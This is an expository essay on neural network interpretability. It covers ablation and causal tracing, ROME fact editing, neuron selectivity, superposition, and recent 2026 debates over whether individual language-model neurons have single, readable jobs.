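If something does change, the network uses the information, but several accounts of what the part does usually remain possible. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation and deriving predictions that rival accounts don't share. If h₁ detects people, switching it off should make a difference when someone is in the way and the battery is full, but not when the battery is low and the kitchen is empty.

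A small effect in such a test doesn't prove that a part is irrelevant, because intervening on one part also affects others. When researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later components partly make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 0.2. If ablating the first head causes the later one to add 0.9, the score falls by only 0.3. An engineer who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the first head hardly matters. Hu and colleagues, citing Rushing and Nanda, report that the amount of self-repair varies from one input to another, so no fixed correction will make the estimate accurate. The engineer could instead hold the later parts at their original activations during the ablation, which would show what the first head contributes when nothing can compensate for it.

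Experiments on zebra finches led to the opposite error. When researchers suddenly silenced a brain region involved in song, the birds' singing broke down at once, which made the region look essential. But when they destroyed the region permanently, the birds sang badly for a while and then recovered. The singing had broken down because the sudden silencing also disrupted the circuits downstream.

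Ablation in a network resembles sudden silencing, since the remaining weights have no chance to adapt. Removing neurons and then retraining is the closest equivalent to a permanent lesion. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, note that researchers compressing networks have removed many neurons this way and recovered overall accuracy. So whether a neuron is necessary depends partly on whether the network is allowed to relearn without it. Someone explaining a decision the robot has already made needs to know about the network as it was at the time.

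A correct list of what each part does doesn't show how the parts depend on each other. Hu and colleagues give the example of a motor-planning area in mice, where neurons in both halves of the brain become active before a movement and predict it. The two halves might maintain the plan independently, or they might depend on each other. Li and colleagues briefly silenced the area in one half and found that its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. These results showed that either half could maintain the plan and that the connection between them allowed one to restore the other, which recordings from a single half could not have established.

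### Tracing a fact and editing it

Research on how language models store facts has directly tested whether knowing a location helps. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". They added noise to "The Space Needle" to spoil the answer, then restored one activation at a time to see which would bring "Seattle" back. They called this form of denoising causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda later questioned its use of noise.

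Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at only the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention only 1.6. The activations just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

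Meng and colleagues then restored early activations while keeping the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so their effect had depended on the MLPs above them. When attention was held fixed instead, the effect remained. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers receive a representation of the subject and output facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact.

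To test this, they tried to change facts in a single layer. An MLP block ends by multiplying a list of neuron activations by a matrix of weights, W. They treated W as a memory in which the activations k that represent a subject are the key, and the output Wk is the stored value. They searched for a new value v that would make the model give the answer they wanted, and changed the matrix so that the same key would retrieve it:

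Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that usually occur, and including it keeps the disturbance to other stored facts small. The method is called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, because it adds a rank-one matrix to W, meaning one column multiplied by one row.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, editing with ROME made the new, false answer more likely than the old one essentially every time, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the right answer was still more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning inserted the false facts just as reliably, but afterward the right answer was more likely for similar subjects in only 40.4% of cases. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field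 to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

The edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit that fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. They traced each one and then used ROME to replace it with a false one at nine different layers. With p for the probability of the false answer, they scored each edit by how much of the possible increase it achieved:

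rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Edits at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, did not work better for facts with a strong tracing effect there, as they should have if location mattered. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits within layers 4 to 9 could change facts even though tracing had placed many of them outside that range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

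With ROME, the layer explained 94.7% of the variation, which left little for tracing to explain. Much of that 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, since ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also used fine-tuning methods and several other editing tasks. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

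Hase and colleagues designed those other tasks to bring editing closer to tracing. They erased the true fact, strengthened it, or replaced it with the model's output when noise hid the subject. In the version closest to tracing, they kept the noise and trained the model to give the right answer despite it. Tracing did best here, but it explained only about 3% more of the variation, and always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose.

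Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work in a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact because a transformer accumulates information over many layers, so a change in one can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, had relied on a finding that layers can be swapped with little effect.

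More generally, they answer that tracing a fact shows a researcher where the network carries information about it, not where to intervene. The same distinction applies to the robot. An engineer could make it ignore people by weakening the connection from h₁ to the stop signal or by disconnecting the brakes, but neither change would show where the network detects people.

Tracing still has some value. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where editing works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues also warn that they tested only short English prompts about simple facts, in two models, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge might behave differently. But Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the traced layers nearly vanishes when one swaps names instead of adding noise, which makes the original location less certain too.

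Researchers have continued to edit models both with and without tracing. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used tracing to choose a layer in a small two-layer model before testing ROME and three later methods, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements, mainly in GPT-2 XL, and used a software library's default layer instead of tracing. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) starts from an edited model and shows how the rank-one change can help identify the edited layer. Localisation is easier there because the edit was made in one place. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still lists editing through localisation as a possible use of interpretability for safety.

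### Neurons that prefer one kind of input

A neuron that is active for dogs and little else looks like the part of an image classifier that recognises dogs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such neurons matter more than others. They used three classifiers, for handwritten digits, small photographs and the large ImageNet collection. For each neuron, or each filter in the two photograph networks, they compared the average activation for its preferred class, μ₁, with the average for all other classes, μ₂:

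selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0 for selectivity, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Morcos and colleagues then measured each neuron's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the whole network performed. The correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095 in the digit network. It was −0.428 in the network for small photographs, so selective filters tended to matter less there, although this came almost entirely from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective filters were no more important than others. The researchers concluded that studying a network through its most selective neurons may be misleading.

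Bau and colleagues measured performance on single classes instead of overall and got a very different result. Their network sorted photographs into 365 types of scene. They labelled each of the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer with the visual concept that best matched the image regions where the filter was most active. They also removed each filter to see which scenes the network then failed to recognise. The four filters that mattered most for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives the accuracy after removing different sets of filters.

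| Filters removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Choosing among all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing at random | 50% | 0.27% |

Removing the four filters most important for recognizing ski resorts lowered the network's accuracy on that scene to 64.0%. Across the other scenes, removing the 20 filters most important to each lowered accuracy to an average of 53.0%.

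Much of the disagreement comes from what the experiments measured. A filter can be vital to one class and look unimportant overall, because losing the ability to recognise ski resorts barely affects average accuracy over 365 kinds of scene. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a direct reply to Morcos and colleagues, also found that highly selective units are crucial for recognising specific classes. Morcos and colleagues had cautioned that they measured selectivity for whole classes, so their result might not apply to neurons that respond to features. Snow is such a feature because it appears in many kinds of scene.

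Bau and colleagues found further evidence in a network that generates images of churches. When they removed the 20 filters that best matched trees, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. Switching on 20 door filters added a door whose size and style suited the building, but almost never put one in the sky or on a tree. This is good evidence that the filters take part in drawing doors. But "door" doesn't fully describe what they do, because their effect depends on what the rest of the network has put in that place.

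Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, raise the different objection that ablation tests a network that learned its task with the neuron present, so it cannot show whether a network needs to learn selective neurons. They had already examined this in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by penalizing selectivity during training. The networks could still largely do their tasks without selectivity, and some performed better. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity is important for learning in the first rounds of training.

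None of this contradicts the ski-resort result, because one network can depend on a snow filter even if another could learn to recognise ski resorts without one. An explanation of a particular decision only has to be true of the network that made it. Leavitt and Morcos's experiment is a reason not to assume that another network trained for the same task will have the same neuron.

### The microprocessor that neuroscientists could not explain

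We can't easily judge whether a method gives the right explanation when nobody knows what that explanation is. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a chip that engineers fully understand, the one in an early Atari games console. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

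"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment on a simulated chip that ran three video games, including Donkey Kong. The researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needed during start-up and the others didn't. A researcher who didn't know about chips might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

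Recording activity was misleading too. Some transistors switched on and off at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as cells in the visual system respond to light. But Jonas and Kording knew that the examples they showed had no direct part in setting the brightness. The correlation probably came from differences between stages of the game.

The ablation results were all correct, and Donkey Kong doesn't start without that transistor. But it would be a mistake to name the transistor after the game, because a game that complicated uses many operations, and "needed for Donkey Kong" is too coarse a description to identify any of them. Jonas and Kording say that even knowing where functions are located is only a very early step towards understanding the chip. The same mistake is easy to make with a robot. If removing a neuron stops only the dishwasher task,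 that neuron might help estimate the distance to shiny surfaces.

A defender of interpretability research can reply that neural networks allow much better experiments than brains do. Besides patching single activations, researchers can retrain a network under different conditions, as Leavitt and Morcos did. This access helps to the extent that researchers use it to isolate single operations, as Meng and colleagues did when they held the MLP outputs fixed. It doesn't help much when someone ablates every neuron in turn and sees which tasks fail. Jonas and Kording had complete access to their simulated chip and still got misleading results. They had no way to make the chip do one thing at a time, and they think the removals could have been more meaningful if it had performed the same mathematical operation at every step.

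Jonas and Kording could recognise a wrong answer about the chip because people had designed it out of registers and adders. Trained networks are harder because nobody designed their parts, and we can't assume in advance that those parts will have such convenient names.

### What localisation is good for

Locating a computation still narrows the search for what it does. To investigate why the network recognises ski resorts, Bau and colleagues could concentrate on 20 of 512 filters and look at what those filters responded to. They used the same approach on images that an attacker had subtly altered to make the network mistake a ski resort for a bedroom. The attack had weakened the responses of the filters for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those for beds, people's heads and sofas.

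Localisation can also support repairs, even if the traced location is not the best place to make them. To change one behaviour without affecting others, an engineer needs to know which parts the others depend on. Localisation can also rule out explanations. If someone claims that the robot stopped because it detected a person, an engineer can test the claim by holding every trace of the person constant inside the network. If this makes no difference to the stop, and no other part has compensated for the change, the claim is wrong. The engineer can conclude this without knowing what the remaining neurons mean.

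How finely we should divide a network to locate a computation depends on why we want to locate it. Williams and colleagues argue against looking for one true way to divide a network into parts. In biology, a process that counts as a single step in one explanation can be a whole mechanism in another, and neither description is more real. Finding a faulty layer may be enough to repair the robot, but explaining its turn towards the dishwasher might require a pattern across several layers.

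Another possibility is to build systems in which functions are easier to locate. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that deep networks are hard to interpret because their parts are so densely connected. They compare them with simpler models such as generalised additive models, which calculate a separate contribution from each input and add them up:

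y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Anyone can see what x₁ contributed, because no other input affects f₁. But the model can't represent cases where one input's effect depends on another, unless its makers add terms for those combinations. A robot that should open the dishwasher only if the door is shut and the task is loading needs such a term.

Seet and colleagues propose hardware with less communication between parts and more computing power within each part. They expect it to compete with ordinary deep networks only on smaller datasets. They argue by analogy because they have not built and tested such a system. The closest experimental support they cite is a training method by Liu and colleagues that penalises long connections between neurons. On small tasks, this method made networks more modular and easier to interpret with only a slight loss of performance.

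It is possible to control a system without understanding how it works. Doctors can change a patient's behaviour by stimulating part of the brain without understanding the computation there, and engineers can steer a language model by adding numbers to its activations. Localised designs would probably make such control easier, but it is less clear that they would make the parts understandable. The Atari chip is about as localised as a computing system can be, with separate areas for its registers and its arithmetic. Yet when researchers removed its transistors one at a time, they found some whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong from running, even though those transistors did nothing specific to that game.

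## Do single neurons correspond to concepts that people have?

Some neurons match words that people already use, as Bau and colleagues' snow and door filters roughly do. Researchers disagree about how typical these neurons are. By 2023 much of the field had given up on naming the neurons in language models, and in 2026 several groups found evidence that it had given up too early.

Neuroscientists have long debated the same question about the brain, where a "grandmother cell" would be a cell that responds only to one concept, such as a person's grandmother. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) gives the basic reason to doubt that an artificial network could consist entirely of such cells. If a network has to represent more independent concepts than it has neurons, there cannot be a separate neuron for each concept. Some neurons must then help represent several concepts, and some concepts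 must be spread over several neurons.

### Cat faces, car fronts and superposition

People first interpreted deep networks through their neurons, and early studies kept finding some that matched recognisable concepts, as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) recounts. A neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, became the standard counterexample because it responded strongly to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed to match concepts even less well. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website.

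If every neuron had a short description, a researcher might be able to work out the network's algorithm from the neurons in a circuit and the connections between them. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, this becomes much harder when the best description of each neuron is a list of unrelated concepts.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen in small trained networks. The arithmetic is easy to follow with two neurons and three concepts. Suppose the activations can be negative, and the robot's network gives each concept its own pattern across both neurons:

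person = (1, 0), pet = (−0.5, 0.87), spill = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept back, a later part of the network multiplies the two activations by that concept's pattern, adds the results and turns a negative total into zero. With only a person in view, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for "person" is 1, and the other two come to −0.5, which becomes zero. Two neurons can therefore represent three concepts without confusion when only one is present. But if a person and a pet appear together, the patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for both fall to 0.5. This interference is the drawback of superposition, but it can be acceptable if the concepts rarely occur together. Anyone who studied the neurons one by one would find them confusing, since the second is positive for pets and negative for spills.

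Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text contains four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next word. Training tries to lower the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A exactly right and otherwise has to guess among three words:

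loss = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes A and B, although the model has only one neuron and stores nothing in overlapping patterns.

Measurements from 2023 made neurons look nearly useless. Bricken and colleagues had a rater score neurons on a scale that went up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, explains that a 0 means the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. Also in 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published an attempt to describe neurons automatically, a project that Cammarata had started. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. Many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite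 a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of learned features.

### Circuits made of neurons

In January 2026 Arora and colleagues challenged one reason for that move, which was researchers' belief that a circuit made of neurons would need far more parts than one made of learned features. They found that much of the difference arose because earlier comparisons had treated the entries of the list that an MLP block adds to the residual stream as neurons, instead of using the neurons' activations. Each entry mixes contributions from every neuron in the block, so there was little reason to expect any single entry to be meaningful. Switching to the activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and the relevance-based attribution method closed the remaining gap.

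On the verb-agreement task described earlier, they scored each circuit by how well it preserved m, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

"Only the circuit" means that every other neuron stays at its average activation, and "nothing" means that every neuron does. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ran the reverse test, in which they held the circuit's neurons at their average activations and left the rest of the network alone. A perfect circuit scores 0 on that test. The 200 or so neurons already mentioned scored close to perfect on both tests, so the rest of the network can't produce the behaviour without them.

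A small circuit isn't necessarily easy to interpret. Very few transistors in the Atari chip mattered only to Donkey Kong, and that didn't make them easier to name correctly. But Arora and colleagues also changed the model's answer about a state's capital by changing the activations of the neurons that map a city to its state. This is better evidence of what the neurons mean than the circuit's size, because the model's answer changed with the proposed intermediate step.

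### A second look at the old evidence

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. The October 2026 essay, offered as a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition.

The cat-and-car neuron may detect a single feature after all. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press report on the essay. The earlier reading relied on feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an artificial image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training pictures included many cats and dogs, so the program could raise the activation by adding bits of whisker and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detects. Cammarata's team kept the artificial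 images closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what makes the neuron's activation most negative.

Other things with the same shape as the cats and cars also activate this neuron, including the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. This suggests that cats and cars share the neuron because of their shape. Round objects such as balls and wheels move its activation in the opposite direction. People do have a concept of this shape, although it would be hard to guess from a list containing "cat" and "car".

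The main example of superposition in the same network was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had interpreted this as a way of storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. 高 writes that the dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, which is useful for recognising both cars and dogs.

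Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture, which made the later layers learn badly, and to the weak tools researchers used to study it at the time. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements from later designs, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The result held for versions that differed in size by a factor of 300.

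The superposition hypothesis predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated things into the same neuron. To test this, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten neurons were interpretable, and each covered more. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. But curves at different angles are already similar, so merging them is an easy way to save space. A language model that has to store thousands of unconnected facts has fewer opportunities for such merges.

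### What counts as one job?

Neurons in many current language models are slightly more complicated than those described so far. Each computes two weighted sums from the residual stream, a gate g and a value u, and multiplies them:

a = f(g) × u

The function f is close to zero when g is negative and close to g when g is large and positive, so the neuron is strongly active only when the gate is open. The sign of u then determines whether the activation is positive or negative. Positive and negative activations add vectors in opposite directions to the residual stream, so Cammarata counts them separately and calls them poles.

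In preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, though many also have minor, related uses. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The 2023 figure was 1.7%, but the models, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" have all changed since then, so the difference doesn't measure how much more interpretable networks have become.

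A lot depends on what counts as related. Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. This history explains the mixture, but it also shows how far the notion of relatedness can stretch. Someone who sees only the finished neuron, as the engineer repairing the robot would, could not connect "iy" to "do it yourself" without knowing about "diy".

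The count also depends on the threshold below which researchers ignore an activation. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. Cammarata says in a footnote that the share of neurons with one job varies with this threshold, with the layer and with what one counts as "one thing". Cammarata therefore treats the number as a rough guide and warns against relying on it too heavily.

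Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the effect of the threshold by comparing neurons with the features of transcoders, which are learned approximations of an MLP layer. They tested how easily one can tell the texts that activate a unit from those that activate other units. On the texts that activated them most strongly, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When the sample covered the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores. They describe a neuron's broader activations as several clusters, each coherent by itself.

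They also found that single neurons in ordinary models barely represent one type of concept, specific word pairs. They searched for the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 word pairs, and these neurons averaged 0.988 out of 1 on the usual statistical measure. But the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly contained the right word pair in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a newer model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. A neuron can evidently be an excellent detector of something on a test set even when other things activate it more strongly. Probes can mislead researchers about a whole layer in the same way.

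### Testing descriptions against the network

In November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed the essay with measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, with many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

They first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This reasonably answers the worry about thresholds, at least for typical text. If the model hardly uses the weak activations, a description of the neuron can mostly leave them out, even if they are messy.

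Besides looking at the texts that caused strong activations, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network drove the neuron each time and which later parts used its output. They grouped these small circuits into what they call modes. Two texts that look unrelated to a reader can belong to the same mode if the network handles them in the same way. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. An appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

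AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. A separate model given only the description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The most informative test connected the descriptions to the model's behaviour. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and had another model estimate the missing activations from the description alone. Putting these estimates into the network undid 73% of the damage that an ideal repair could undo. In a hypothetical case where switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and an ideal repair would remove 0.08 of this, a description that scores 73% would remove about 0.058. The repair works only if the estimates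 are high on the right tokens, so a description that merely sounded right would not achieve this. However, the figure applies to strong activations, and more than a quarter of the repairable damage remained.

The pseudonymous researcher testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that all these results depend on which texts the researchers used. People want to interpret networks mainly because networks do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary documents might fail on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, or on patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. Similarly, a 2.9% average rise in loss over a large body of text could hide a few unusual cases in which the discarded activations were essential, and those are the cases in which someone is likely to ask the robot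 why it acted as it did.

### The neuron that adds "John"

The engineer's answer about the robot named an invented neuron, number 2,760 in layer 28. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, has a real neuron with that number. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found it active in two unrelated prompts. The answer to one was John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the answer to the other was John, the author of the fourth Gospel.

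Judging by what activates it, this looks like another cat-and-car neuron, and it's hard to think of a V shape that would connect hacking tools with the New Testament. Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what the neuron contributes, which is its activation a times a fixed list of weights w. Only a depends on the text. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice the network adds a positive multiple of −w. For example, an activation of −3 would add 3 × (−w). To interpret this vector, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to see which concepts a model is representing partway through its layers. For this neuron, the lens gave the token "John" in both prompts. An earlier automated description, based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention John.

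Shone and Dunlap then found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that each output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

Some of this tidiness is built into the architecture. Since w never changes, a neuron pole can only push the residual stream in one direction, however varied the texts that activate it. That direction could still have represented a mixture, such as "John" and the colour green, but the 1% figure is evidence that such mixtures are rare. The 1% does not include the John neuron, even though it activates for two quite different reasons.

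Whether the neuron's meaning is what triggers it or what it contributes depends on what one wants to explain. Its contribution is the better guide to what will happen if someone changes it, because turning it off should make "John" less likely whatever the topic. Its triggers are a better guide to when it will be active again. The answer can't be what triggers the neuron, because the model is still working it out, so a description such as "active when the answer is John" doesn't cover both, though it may seem to. Other parts of the network must have identified the password program in one prompt and the Gospel in the other, and a good explanation of why the model wrote "John" in either case would have to include that step.

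The robot's neuron h₁ shows why this matters to a user. Suppose it becomes active both when a person is in the way and when the battery is low, and adds to the stop signal in both cases. Judged only by its contribution, it is a clean "stop" neuron. But a user who asks why the robot stopped learns nothing new from hearing that the stop neuron was active. They need to know which condition activated it. The modes that Tigges and colleagues use keep this information, because they record what drives a neuron as well as what uses its output.

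In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both what activates them and what they add, and used them for safety work on open models. Steering a model's behaviour relies on what a neuron adds, and the neurons did this about as well as methods that require training. Detecting harmful text relies on what activates a neuron. At this task, the neurons beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results are consistent with neurons being tidier in their outputs than in their inputs, though the comparison is loose because the trained methods differ between the two tasks.

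### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token to stay within that limit.

Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every token passes through all their neurons. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

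| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also repeated the count on the model that Tigges and colleagues had used. Besides the experts that the router chooses, this model has one shared expert that is always on, which the original measurement left untouched. Including the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept under the original rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together instead gives 12%. These shares are still small, but the original figure made the model look sparser than it is.

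They also found that, in two mixture-of-experts models, neurons responded to few distinct tokens only when measured on the tokens that the router had sent to their expert. When they sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. They have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. The choice of expert in that model depends much less on which token it is, so the original result may still hold.

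These findings are compatible with the claim that individual neurons are readable, since a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if each had a single clear job. The group plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate. But their numbers weaken the hope that readable neurons will make large models easy to understand, because the number of neurons to read grows with the model.

### Where superposition may remain

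Anyone who thinks neurons mostly have one job each still has to answer the argument that a network with more concepts than neurons must overlap them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that researchers looked for this overlap in the wrong place, and that a well-trained transformer that is short of capacity overlaps its concepts in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

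One reason is that the stream requires much more compression. Every layer writes to the same list of numbers, which has only 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's 32 layers together have more than 450,000 neurons, and each adds its own vector to that list. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other, so the vectors must overlap. But a space of that size has room for far more directions that are *almost* at right angles, and these interfere with each other only slightly.

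Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. In the example with the person and the pet, two concepts at once already halve both readings. If the neurons that read the stream also had overlapping roles, their errors would add to those from the stream and carry over into later layers. The network could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. There is also indirect evidence from VPD, a method that splits a network's weights into simpler components. It found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, but one would expect more if the blocks were packing in extra concepts.

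This is a prediction based mainly on theory, and Linsefors presents it as a current belief. It would explain why Cammarata and Elhage and colleagues could both be partly right, and how a neuron can be easy to interpret while the numbers it receives are not. The John neuron adds one clear thing to the residual stream, but thousands of other neurons add to the same 4,096 numbers.

### What a list of readable neurons leaves out

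The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons per token to preserve nearly everything it predicts in ordinary text when the other neurons are set to zero. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 for verb agreement. The models and methods differ, but the numbers are so far apart mainly because the questions differ. Arora and colleagues asked only why the model gave "are" a higher probability than "is", and they left the other neurons at their average activations, which kept in place anything that both verbs required. Miller says people usually ask contrastive questions like this one, and asking one here seems to make the explanation a thousand times shorter.

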